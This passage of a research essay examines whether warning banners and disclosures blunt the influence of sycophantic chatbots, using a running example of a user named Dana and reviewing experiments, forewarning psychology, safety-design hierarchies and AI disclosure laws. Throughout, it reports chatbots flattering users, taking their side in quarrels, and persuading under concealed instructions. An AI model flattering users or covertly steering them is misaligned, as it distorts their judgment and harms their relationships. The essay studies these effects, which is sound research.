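Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to conclude that a banner had no meaningful benefit only if its interval stopped short of an improvement of 0.15. Of the six results, the effects of the AI-only banner and the long banner on willingness to repair clearly meet that standard. The rounded figures are not precise enough to tell whether the AI-only banner's effect on feeling right does too. The other three intervals extend to improvements of 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20, so they do not rule out a meaningful benefit.

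Combining the two sycophancy banners gives a somewhat sharper answer. With about 652 people in each group, the standard error of the combined comparison is roughly:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1304}+\frac{1}{652}}\approx 0.048$$

The average effect is then −0.085 on feeling right (interval about −0.18 to 0.01) and 0.025 on willingness to repair (interval about −0.07 to 0.12). This calculation was not preregistered, but it suggests that the banners have no meaningful effect on willingness to repair and may make people very slightly less sure that they were right.

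A very slight change would not help Dana much. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, flattered and criticised participants differed by 1.04 points on this question. If answers in the banner trial had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an effect of 0.085 standard deviations would be about 0.13 points, or an eighth of that difference. Even the optimistic end of the combined interval would be about a quarter of that difference.

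The paper's title states that labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI "but not its influence". That is fair for willingness to repair, but it overstates the contrast for people's sense of being right. The banners lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the sense of being right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the first result was statistically significant, but a trial of this size can't distinguish between effects that close together.

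Another, simpler explanation for the lack of influence is that the banners barely changed what people thought of the chatbot. If a warning changes people's judgment of their own conduct half as much as it changes their opinion of the chatbot, the true effect on their judgment would be around 0.06. A trial with 650 people per group would detect an effect of that size only about one time in five.

Everyone in the trial talked to the flattering chatbot, so the trial also could not measure how much the chatbot influenced them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who had consulted an extra-sycophantic chatbot about practical decisions ended up about as far apart as people who had consulted nobody. If the same is true of quarrels, the participants may have left with the opinion they arrived with, and the banner would have had no influence to undo.

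### A clearer gap, in two more experiments

Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) provide better evidence that people can come to see a chatbot differently while it influences them about as much as before. They tested a written warning about sycophancy on 940 people and a video of the AI validating others on another 650. In the pooled results, the interventions lowered the perceived objectivity of the chatbot (*g* = −0.23) but hardly affected how far it changed people's attitudes (*g* = −0.04). The change in perception is about twice as large as in the banner trial, so a weak warning is a less convincing explanation for the small effect on attitudes.

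If the 1,590 participants were split evenly between a warning and no warning, the margin of error would be about ±0.10, and more groups would make it wider. With that margin, the interventions could still have reduced attitude change by 0.14, but they probably did not reduce it as much as they reduced perceived objectivity.

The video comes closest to the picture of the two phones. Watching the AI agree with one person after another ought to help Dana see how little its agreement means, but it apparently didn't help participants enough to change their attitudes. However, the video shows a chatbot flattering strangers, while the two phones would show it telling Dana's own sister that Dana was in the wrong.

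Ye, Kraut and Rathje describe the problem as "sycophancy blindness", in which people fail to recognise a chatbot's agreement with them as bias. An earlier paper by Rathje and other colleagues, quoted in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, described people's "blindness to sycophantic AI". "Blindness" fits the finding that people consider agreeable chatbots unbiased, but it fits the warning trials less well, because people there saw the bias somewhat better and the chatbot still influenced them.

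Some users notice sycophancy without being told about it. On the Reddit forum that Noshin and colleagues studied, many people found flattery irritating rather than harmful, and only about 0.26% of users expressed concern that it inflated people's sense of their own importance. So a person can find a chatbot's compliments annoying and still accept its account of an argument.

According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) similarly found that warning labels did not reduce sycophantic AI's tendency to make people overconfident in political discussions.

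Even without a warning, people's ratings of a chatbot can also diverge from its effect on them, as happened when Cheng and colleagues told participants that a reply came from an AI. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the AI's tone also moderately changed moral trust in it, but not its influence. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study trusted the objective version of the chatbot less than the ordinary one, though both changed participants' opinions about equally often. A banner that changed trust by a fraction of a standard deviation is unlikely to have had a large effect on people's judgment, since larger changes to the chatbot itself did not always have one.

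### Teaching people to ask differently

Unlike a banner, a lesson can change what users type and therefore what the chatbot replies. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* describes a small experiment with such a lesson. The 60 participants were 50 years old on average and had little experience with chatbots. For each of four imaginary survival scenarios, they ranked items by importance, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. Halfway through the experiment, they watched two training videos.

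Everyone first watched a video introducing AI and its sycophantic tendencies. A second video gave 28 people general advice on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for agreement and bias, and to write prompts that made agreement less likely, for example by leaving out their own assumptions, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. Since both groups had learned about sycophancy, the experiment tested whether knowing what to do about it helps.

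The chatbot repeated some of people's mistakes in its advice. For every four extra wrong items in a person's first ranking, the advice contained about one more wrong item. The more of these errors the chatbot repeated, the worse the person's final ranking was.

After the sycophancy lesson, the chatbot was less likely to put a person's wrong items in the exact positions the person had chosen. The odds were about three-quarters lower than in the other group (odds ratio 0.26, interval 0.09 to 0.73). But the chatbot repeated just as many of the wrong items overall, and people's final rankings were not detectably more accurate. With so few participants, only a fairly large improvement would have been easy to detect.

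Even the encouraging result needs caution. Before the lesson, the chatbot had followed the order of people's wrong items more closely in the group that later learned about sycophancy, and unusually high measurements tend to be followed by lower ones anyway. The researchers also point out that the chatbot may repeat what people write because it is already in the conversation, rather than from a tendency to please.

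A lesson could still suit Dana better than the banner because it would give her an instruction, which the banner doesn't. She could describe the quarrel as one between two sisters, without saying which one she is, and ask for the best case for each. But she would have to want that answer on the evening she is looking for comfort, and she would still choose which facts to include.

Lessons can also make people distrust good advice. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high-school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it goes wrong, then had them solve maths puzzles with recommendations that were wrong half the time. Students accepted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it did lead them to ignore more of the correct ones. A warning to Dana could fail similarly by making her more suspicious of the chatbot in general, including when it gives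 her good advice, such as to apologise.

### Flattery that people see through

Marketing researchers have found that flattery can work on people who know it is insincere. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta (2010) had people read a leaflet in which a clothing store complimented them on their sense of style and invited them to shop there. The store had never seen them, and its motive was obvious.

People discounted the compliments when they had time to think, but rated the store more favourably when they had to answer quickly. Chan and Sengupta concluded that the initial pleased reaction persists alongside the considered opinion and better predicts what people do later. The effect was weaker among people who had first thought about something they valued in themselves, which suggests that flattery appeals most to people who feel in need of it. Dana, exhausted and ashamed after her sister's call,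 is in roughly that state.

This could explain the banner trial. The banner would correct the considered opinion that people report in a questionnaire, while their pleased reaction would go on shaping their judgment. But the two experiments measured different things. Chan and Sengupta measured how people felt about the flatterer, and did not show that readers of the leaflet came to believe they were better dressed. In the banner trial, people's opinion of the flatterer fell slightly, while their opinion of themselves hardly changed.

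Nobody measured quick reactions in the banner trial either. Researchers could measure them by asking people to judge their own part in the quarrel within a few seconds and then again after reflection. If Chan and Sengupta's account applies, the banner should change the second answer more than the first.

### Why people might distrust the chatbot and still agree with it

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three explanations, none of which the trial set out to test. One is that sycophancy works by making people feel understood, validated and cared for, whereas a banner addresses what they think. The data are consistent with this, since the banners did not reduce those feelings and had little effect on people's judgment.

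The experiments by Rathje and colleagues count against this explanation, because one-sided facts changed people's attitudes and validation did not. The finding that tone made no difference also counts against it, although a person can feel validated by a cold reply that takes their side. The questionnaire in the banner trial also mixed kindness with agreement, because it combined feeling "understood" and "cared for" with feeling "validated" and "affirmed", which depend partly on whether the chatbot takes the person's side. Researchers could separate kindness from agreement by having one chatbot comfort people without taking their side and another take their side without comforting them.

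The third-person effect, the belief that other people are easier to sway than oneself, seems to explain Dana's case best. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison described it in 1983, and Paul, Salwen and Dupagne found in a 2000 meta-analysis that the effect was large, with a correlation of about .50.

One detail of the trial suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The researchers asked how objective the replies had seemed "in this conversation", and people who had seen a sycophancy banner gave lower ratings. At least some of them must have applied the warning to their own chat, unless they were only repeating the banner. A warning can also work without being personal. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports experiments in which a general notice that AI can be set up to persuade roughly halved the effect of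 political chatbots.

More specific warnings might still do better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that marks manipulative wording in individual replies and explains the tactic. Among 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, those with the interface shifted 78% less towards that aim. A similar tag on the sentence about Dana's sister would be harder for Dana to dismiss than a banner that never changes. But the interface also revealed that the chatbot had a hidden motive, so the result can't be attributed to specific wording alone. One person who tried an early version had already had "the feeling that it was trying to push me", whereas Dana doesn't feel pushed because the chatbot is agreeing with her.

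Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a label may make people rely on a system more by giving them a false sense that they understand how it works. This may affect some users, but it probably isn't the main reason the banners achieved so little. They cite the experiment by Puppart and Aru, but after the lesson those students did not accept more of the chatbot's wrong answers, and they rejected more of its right ones. In the banner trial, trust fell, and people who had seen a sycophancy banner were, if anything, slightly less sure that they were right.

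Fourth, the harm may lie in what the chatbot leaves out. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely than critical ones to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The chatbot in the banner trial was also instructed not to bring up an apology. A banner can make Dana trust such a reply less, but she won't learn from it that her sister had been counting on her for weeks. Even if she ignores the reply completely, she still has only her original version of events.

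This explanation fits the null result on repair particularly well, because people seldom apologise just because they have heard less praise. Researchers could test it by showing some participants the banner and others a short statement of how the other person might see the quarrel. If missing information is the problem, the statement should help more than the banner.

### What a perfectly rational Dana would make of the word "may"

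The example of the five disagreements can show how much a warning should help someone who believes it. Dana starts out 60% sure that her sister is unfair, and the chatbot reminds her of four occasions when her sister was at fault and one when she wasn't. From an honest source, that mixture would be 64 times likelier if the sister were unfair. In the model by Batista and Griffiths, a sycophantic source would produce it just as readily either way. If *s* is the probability Dana gives to the chatbot being sycophantic, her odds become:

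$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{1}{\frac{1-s}{64}+s}$$

| How likely Dana thinks it is that the chatbot is sycophantic | How sure she should be that her sister is unfair |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 100% | 60% |

A rational user would therefore respond strongly even to moderate suspicion. The participants did not respond much, so perhaps they never became suspicious enough, or perhaps they had made up their minds about an old quarrel long before they discussed it with the chatbot.

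What Dana believes after many evenings depends on how she interprets the word "may" in the banner. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot always takes her side. Then no number of one-sided examples can raise her odds that her sister is unfair above 3 to 1, or 75%. If she instead thinks the chatbot takes her side on half of all evenings and is honest on the rest, each one-sided evening multiplies her odds by about 1.97, and after ten of them she is 99.9% sure that her sister is unfair. She has believed the banner throughout, but she mistakenly assumes that about five of the ten evenings were honest and doesn't become suspicious when all ten go her way.

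In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used simulations to study a more extreme version of this problem, in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations. They argue that this can happen even to someone who updates their beliefs perfectly.

On this account, the word "may" was too weak for the trial's chatbot, which had instructions to take everyone's side. A stronger and more accurate banner would have told people that the chatbot would agree with them whatever they had done. That wording would be false for an ordinary chatbot, which sides with people often but not always. No trial seems to have compared the two wordings.

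### Whether using the chatbot less counts as protection

The banners did reduce how much people wanted to use the chatbot again, by 0.15 for the short version and 0.11 for the long one. Ibrahim and colleagues treat this as reducing dependence on sycophantic AI. If the harm builds up over many conversations, having fewer of them should reduce it, even if each one influences people as much as before.

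That would make the banner a "use less" label, although it reads like a "use safely" one. It could reduce harm by no more than it reduced use. If Dana had 5% fewer flattering conversations and each did the same damage, she would avoid about 5% of the damage. The actual drop in use is unknown, because participants answered a single question about a chatbot they had first used minutes earlier, and behaviour usually changes less than intentions do.

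The average also doesn't show which users would leave. People who already doubt a chatbot may find it easy to use it less, while those who depend on it for comfort would lose the most by doing so. The banners did not make people feel any less understood, which gives lonely users a reason to keep coming back. If mostly occasional users cut back, the total number of flattering conversations would fall, but the people at greatest risk would be no better protected.

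If a banner drives users away, companies have a reason to make their chatbots less sycophantic so that they no longer need one. That would benefit everyone, including people who never read the banner. But the users who leave might move to a rival without a banner. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among unlabelled chatbots in their separate study of sycophancy and social life, just over half picked the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found little evidence that users' choices push the market towards more harmful sycophancy.

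Using a chatbot less is good for someone only if what they do instead is better, and an ordinary chatbot may well be better than no advice. On the evening of the quarrel, Dana would gain most if the banner led her to talk to someone who also knows her sister. But she might instead call a friend who doesn't know her sister, hears only Dana's account, and takes her side too.

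## Why warnings about a persuader's intent work better

Some warnings about AI work better than Dana's banner. Two research teams tested warnings about chatbots that try to change people's political opinions, and both found that the warnings removed a good part of the chatbots' effect. Those chatbots often argued for things people did not want to believe, whereas Dana's chatbot tells her what she would like to hear. The evidence that this difference explains the results is weaker than it looks.

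### Two warnings about political chatbots

In July 2026 Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked 1,500 British adults to discuss a policy proposal with a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to win support for the proposal with facts and evidence, and to conceal this goal. One group saw no notice. A second saw an identity disclosure, the kind of notice European law now requires, on a card before the chat and in a banner during it. A third also saw an intent disclosure. Their card included the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position the chatbot would argue for, and part of its instructions, including the order to hide its goal.

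| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Identity disclosure | 13.1 |
| Identity and intent disclosure | 6.3 |

After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the identity disclosure probably had an effect of no more than about two points in either direction. Adding the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). This reduction was small (*d* = 0.25), but it was half of the shift the chatbot had produced. Everyone had already heard that the conversation was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so even people without a card had some reason to be suspicious.

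The card combined the stated goal, the printed instructions and the revelation of secrecy, so the experiment can't show which accounted for most of its effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose 60 proposals on which an earlier chatbot had been fairly persuasive, and people saw the disclosure in only one conversation.

Orchinik and Rand tested a plainer warning on 3,208 Americans. In their first experiment, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, they discussed one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's opinion, but its side was random for people who started near the middle. People given the general warning read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information "in a biased or selective way". In the second experiment, another group read the same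 text and was also told which way this chatbot would argue.

On average, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (interval 36.8 to 59.5), but that figure depends on the method of averaging. In points, the warnings reduced the change by 2.06, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.42:

$$\frac{2.06}{8.42}\approx 24\%$$

The higher figure is an average of the percentages calculated for each topic. This method may inflate the result, because a topic on which the unwarned group happened to move a lot would show a larger percentage reduction and also tend to count for more in the average. However, 24% may be too low. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, whatever happens in between, and the chatbot usually argued in that direction. Some of the 8.42 points may therefore not be persuasion, and if so, the warning removed more than 24% of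 the real effect. The warning clearly helped, but it is less certain here than in the British experiment that it halved the effect.

Orchinik and Rand detected little added effect from naming the chatbot's aim. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, each with a margin of error of more than three points. The general warning used the words "can" and "may", so the "may" in Dana's banner probably doesn't explain by itself why the banner did so little.

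These warnings did not reliably lower people's trust in generative AI as a whole (it fell by 0.8 points out of 100, interval −0.7 to 2.4). Dana's banner had roughly the opposite result. It slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but did not reliably change how much the chatbot influenced them. The comparison is loose, because one question was about all generative AI and the other was about a particular chatbot.

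Disclosing a persuader's intent can also make people discount accurate information. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an automated fact-check on their chatbot's claims, 95.7% were rated accurate, so the disclosure made people respond less to information that was mostly true, though one-sided.

### What people do when they recognise persuasion

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn what persuaders want, what tactics they use and how to cope with them. A shopper gives "that colour really suits you" less weight from a sales assistant on commission than from a friend, because the shopper recognises the assistant's words as a sales technique. On this account, a disclosure helps when it lets people apply what they already know about persuaders. Consistent with this, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the intent disclosure were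 more aware afterwards that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, while the identity disclosure did not raise this awareness.

Psychologists studied such warnings, called forewarnings, long before chatbots existed. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of experiments in which people learned that they were about to hear a message against their own opinion. The table shows how a warning changed their attitudes after the message. The comparison is with people who heard the message without a warning, except in part of the row on writing down thoughts. Negative numbers mean more resistance.

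| Experiments | Effect of the warning (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Main set of 17 | −0.38 |
| Topic with immediate consequences for the listener | −0.92 |
| Same experiments, topic with few such consequences | −0.01 |
| People wrote down their thoughts before the message | −0.64 |
| A task distracted people before the message | 0.20 (not reliable) |

A typical topic was a new compulsory exam for students. Those who expected to sit it resisted much more strongly than those who heard it was years away. The results for distraction and for writing down thoughts suggest that people use the time after a warning to prepare a defence, although each result is based on only three experiments. In two of the three experiments on writing down thoughts, the comparison group heard neither the warning nor the message, so the −0.64 is not directly comparable with the other figures. Telling people that someone would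 try to persuade them worked about as well as telling them which position the speaker would take (−0.45 and −0.42). This fits Orchinik and Rand's findings, where two warnings also produced similar results.

Before the message arrived, however, warned people moved towards the position they expected to hear (*d* = 0.37), especially if the speaker was an expert. Wood and Quinn argue that people gave way early to avoid the embarrassment of being persuaded later. The shift largely disappeared if the experimenter cancelled the message.

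Dana's quarrel matters to her at least as much as an exam, so these results suggest she should be quick to resist persuasion. But she is upset, and the chatbot replies soon after she first sees the banner, so she has little time to prepare a defence. She also doesn't see anyone trying to persuade her.

### Being shown that one can be fooled

In 2002 Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and their colleagues published three experiments on whether people resist adverts less because they believe adverts fool only other people (the third-person effect). They taught students to notice adverts that rely on bogus authorities, such as an actor posing as an expert. The lesson made those adverts less persuasive and adverts with genuine experts more persuasive, which is better than making students suspicious of all adverts.

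The third experiment compared two versions of the lesson. One told students that these adverts could fool them. The other first asked students how convincing they found an advert with a fake expert, then pointed out that anyone who found it even somewhat convincing had been fooled. The demonstration produced the clearest resistance to later adverts of this kind, while telling students they were vulnerable had much less effect.

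The political warnings worked without a demonstration, so people don't always need one. They may need it more when nobody seems to be targeting them. For Dana, an equivalent of Sagarin's demonstration would be a live version of the two phones, in which the chatbot tells her she is right and then shows her the answer it gave to the same story told from her sister's side.

### Alerts during the conversation

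People have to remember a notice shown before a conversation until it becomes relevant. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested alerts that appear at the moment of manipulation. In the study, published in August, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot's script called for a manipulative reply at ten points. For example, it praised one hotel at length and gave a single plain sentence to a cheaper, better-rated one.

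For some participants, a separate AI model checked each reply. When it detected a manipulative tactic, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, and a message appeared with the name of the suspected tactic and a question about it. Some of these participants could dismiss the message, while others had to write an answer before continuing. Two other groups learned about the tactics beforehand.

| Group (30 people each) | Chatbot's suggestions followed |
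|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alert they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert they had to answer | 63.0% |

Only the alert that people could dismiss did reliably better than no help. Half of those without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw this alert. Yet those who saw it did not report more awareness of manipulation afterwards or mark more of the chatbot's messages as manipulative. Across all five groups, 80% of participants marked none of the manipulative messages.

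So people may be able to resist a tactic without being able to report that they noticed it. Or they may have noticed it but seen no need to mark a message that a dog had just barked at. With 30 people per group, only fairly large differences in awareness would have shown up. The alerts may also have made people refuse suggestions in general. The dog barked about four times per person at replies that the script did not mark as manipulative, and the published results compare only the steered choices, so they don't show whether people refused other suggestions too.

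One tactic was sycophancy, in which the chatbot complimented the user's taste or judgment and then made a suggestion. People accepted 77% of these suggestions, the highest share for any tactic, and marked only 4% of the messages as manipulative. But nobody received the same suggestions without the compliment, so people may have accepted them just because they were sensible. The 77% figure also combines all five groups, so it doesn't show whether the alerts helped against flattery in particular.

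### Can people argue against a message they welcome?

The political experiments seem to suggest an explanation for the failure of sycophancy labels:

1. A warning reduces persuasion by making people argue against the message.
2. People argue against claims they resist.
3. A sycophantic chatbot makes claims that its users welcome.
4. So a warning about sycophancy gives users nothing to argue against.

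The first step has some support. In the British experiment, people who saw the intent disclosure reported more counterarguing than those who saw only the identity disclosure, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. They also argued more in the chat itself, where 15.5% used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.5%. But counterarguing is unlikely to explain the whole benefit. If it did, each extra point on the scale would have to prevent this much attitude change:

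$$\frac{6.83}{0.49}\approx 14\text{ points}$$

That is more than the average person moved without any notice. The questionnaire may have missed some of the arguing, and people answered it after giving their final attitude, so the order of events is also uncertain. Still, many people probably gave the chatbot's facts less weight without working out what was wrong with them. This matters for Dana because she can give less weight to a claim she likes as easily as to one she dislikes. A rational Dana did this in the earlier calculation about the five disagreements.

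The second step is true as a general tendency, since people who already supported a proposal argued less with the chatbot than those who opposed it. But the argument depends on a more specific claim, that a warning adds little counterarguing among supporters. The next table gives the levels implied by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's statistical model.

| Support for the proposal beforehand | Counterarguing without a notice (1 to 7) | With the intent disclosure |
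|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 100 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 50 out of 100 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 90 out of 100 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The disclosure raised counterarguing by about half a point among strong supporters and three-quarters of a point among strong opponents, a difference that was not statistically significant. So people seem able to argue with a message they broadly agree with once they know its purpose. The card told supporters that the chatbot would try to make them agree even more, which they could resist while still supporting the policy.

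This is incomplete evidence against the second step. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that the effect of the disclosure did not vary with initial support, but they report tests only of anger and counterarguing. They did not test whether the disclosure reduced attitude change equally among supporters and opponents, which matters most here. Other researchers could check this with the experiment's data, though strong supporters had little room to move further up the scale.

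The older research provides little evidence on warnings about messages that people already agree with. Wood and Quinn's main analyses include only messages that people disagreed with. They found four studies of warnings about messages on people's own side, which measured attitudes before the message arrived and together showed no reliable effect (*d* = −0.10, interval −0.45 to 0.26). Orchinik and Rand's chatbots also mostly argued against people's opinions.

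The third step holds for most of what a flattering chatbot tells its users, but people's wishes can be mixed. Dana is ashamed of cancelling by text and half suspects that she owes her sister an apology. When the chatbot tells her she did nothing wrong, it contradicts that suspicion, so she does have an argument against it. A warning might help people who are unsure they were right more than people who are certain.

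Another problem may be worse for sycophancy warnings. According to Wood and Quinn, people who expect an attack on their opinions partly respond by strengthening them. This protects them against a hostile message. But if Dana responds to a warning by rehearsing the reasons she was right, she moves in the direction the chatbot is already pushing her. She could distrust its reply, think the matter through herself, and still end up more certain than before.

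### A chatbot with no hidden purpose

The political warnings may have worked because they exposed a persuader. The British chatbot was working for a campaign and had instructions to hide its aim. Nobody has set up an ordinary chatbot to turn Dana against her sister. Its sycophancy is a side effect of training, so an honest notice can describe the tendency but has no hidden intent to disclose, and persuasion knowledge may be of little help.

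This explanation has difficulties too, because Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as the one that revealed a particular plan. But the general warning did tell people that a chatbot can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information". Suggesting a motive may be enough, and the sycophancy banners did not suggest one.

Companies have a motive that a notice could disclose. They want people to enjoy using their chatbots, and they sometimes train the chatbots on users' ratings. But disclosing a commercial motive doesn't always protect people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its influence.

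The trial of Dana's banner can't settle the question. Its chatbot was instructed to take the user's side, but the banners did not disclose this, so the trial combined a weaker notice with a more welcome message. There may also have been less influence for the banners to remove than in the political experiments.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the notice and the chatbot's side independently. They would recruit people with moderate opinions, who have room to move either way, and assign each person to a chatbot that argues for or against their opinion. Half of each group would see a notice of the chatbot's intent, such as "This chatbot has been instructed to strengthen the opinion you already hold" or "to change the opinion you hold", and the other half would see no notice. Another group would answer the same questions twice without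 using a chatbot, so that researchers could separate each chatbot's effect from ordinary drift in people's opinions.

| Explanation | When the chatbot disagrees with the user | When it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| People can't argue against what they welcome | The disclosure reduces its influence | Little or no effect |
| Sycophancy labels fail because they reveal no intent | The disclosure reduces its influence | The disclosure reduces its influence |
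| Warned people defend the opinion they already hold | The disclosure reduces its influence | The opinion hardens further |

The experiment would not need to be enormous. Suppose the disclosure removes 6.8 points of influence from a disagreeing chatbot, as in Britain, and none from an agreeing one. If answers vary as much as they did there (a standard deviation of 19.4 points after adjustment for starting attitudes), the number of people needed in each of the four main groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

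$$n\approx 4\left(\frac{2.8\times 19.4}{6.8}\right)^2\approx 255$$

That makes about 1,000 people, plus those without a chatbot. If the disclosure worked half as well against agreement as against disagreement, the researchers would need about four times as many.

The researchers could add groups that see Dana's actual banner, to compare a warning about a chatbot's tendency with one about its instructions. They would also need to repeat the experiment with real quarrels, because people may judge their own behaviour differently from a housing policy. The chatbot would defend either the participant or the other person in the quarrel. Someone in Dana's position would read "This chatbot has been instructed to convince you that you were right", and a week later the researchers would ask whether she had rung her sister.

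## Rules for warning chatbot users, and the alternatives to a warning

Even a better-worded notice would leave the flattery in place and rely on Dana to resist it every evening, whatever her mood. Safety engineers prefer to keep warnings for hazards they can't remove or block, so they would try changing the chatbot first.

### Design, guard, warn

The usual order of preference is to design a hazard out, then to guard against it, and only then to warn about it. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) illustrates this with ordinary products. A manufacturer can design out the fire risk of a hair spray by choosing a propellant that doesn't burn. A guard keeps people away from a hazard that remains. It can be an object, such as a rubber glove, or a procedure, such as requiring a prescription for a drug. Warnings come last because people may miss them,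 misunderstand them or ignore them.

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, an American guide to workplace safety, has five levels instead of three and explains their order by how much effort each requires from workers. Removing a toxic chemical protects workers even if they do nothing, whereas a mask protects only those who wear it correctly every time.

Manufacturers don't always follow the order, especially when customers like the hazardous feature. Most cars sold in the United States have front seats that recline almost flat. If a passenger lies back while the car is moving, the shoulder belt lifts off the chest and can't restrain them properly. Carmakers could limit the angle, or fit a switch that stops the car from driving off with a seat down. Instead they put a warning in the owner's manual, partly because they believe customers want the feature. Chatbot companies are tempted to do the same,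 since the people in Naveed and Fain's experiment gave the most accurate version the worst ratings.

| Approach | Car seat | Flattering chatbot | Who has to make the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A seat that can't recline too far | Training or instructions that reduce flattery | The company, once per version |
| Guard | A switch that stops the car from driving off | Age checks, parental controls | The company or a parent |
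| Warn | A line in the manual | A banner, an identity disclosure, a break reminder | Dana, in every conversation |

A rough calculation shows why the order matters. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a quarrel and it flatters 25 of them, the rate that Anthropic's classifier found in conversations about relationships. A redesign that halves the rate, as Anthropic managed between two versions of Opus, spares 12 or 13 people. Suppose instead that one reader in ten discounts the reply because of a warning banner, which is probably an overestimate. The banner then protects two or three of the 25 flattered people, but seven or eight of the other 75 discount sound advice.

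### What companies have to tell users

Lawmakers have mostly started with notices. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must state that it is artificial. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them this even if no one would mistake the chatbot for a human, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also tell all users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors".

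According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments to the bill removed the three-hourly reminder for users not known to be minors and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, which lost the bill some of its support.

Eleven other states have passed similar laws, and nine of the 12 take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all 12 laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. The states differ on whether the notice has to reappear during long conversations.

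Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, and authorities can now enforce it (Dent (2026), in *EU announces new rules on AI transparency*). Companies must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, by the first interaction at the latest. The law makes an exception where this is obvious, but the law firm William Fry reports that the European Commission's guidelines interpret the exception narrowly. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, notes that businesses must also generally tell people when they use an emotion recognition system. This rule probably doesn't cover a chatbot that responds to the shame in Dana's typed messages, because the Act's definition covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice.

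| Rule | What users learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | That the chatbot is an AI; minors also get a reminder to take a break | When people could be misled; every three hours for known minors |
| Laws in 11 other states | That the chatbot is an AI | At the start, or repeatedly, depending on the state |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That the chatbot is an AI | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
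| New York bill A09317 | Psychological risks and dependency | Not law; in committee in January 2026 |

None of these notices has to mention sycophancy. The New York bill, summarised in BillTrack50's *NY A09317* (2025), comes closest because it would at least name a harm. Dana already knows that her chatbot is an AI, so she would learn nothing new from the notices in force. Identity disclosures had no detectable effect on people's judgments in the two trials that tested them.

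Break reminders are no better suited to her problem. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing them to ChatGPT users during long sessions. A pop-up asked whether it was a good time for a break and offered a button to keep chatting. The company does not seem to have published how many people stopped. The closest evidence is TikTok's test of a 60-minute limit, which reduced teenagers' use by 1.4%.

Reminders can also come too late. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, eight turns with a flattering or critical chatbot produced a clear difference in how right people felt. At two minutes a turn, that takes 16 minutes. California's reminders for teenagers come every three hours, so a teenager could have 11 such conversations before seeing the first one.

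### Reminders that may hurt lonely users

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that reminding people a chatbot isn't human could do harm. They think reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. Laestadius also warns against assuming that mandatory reminders will do much for people "who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation" (UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*).

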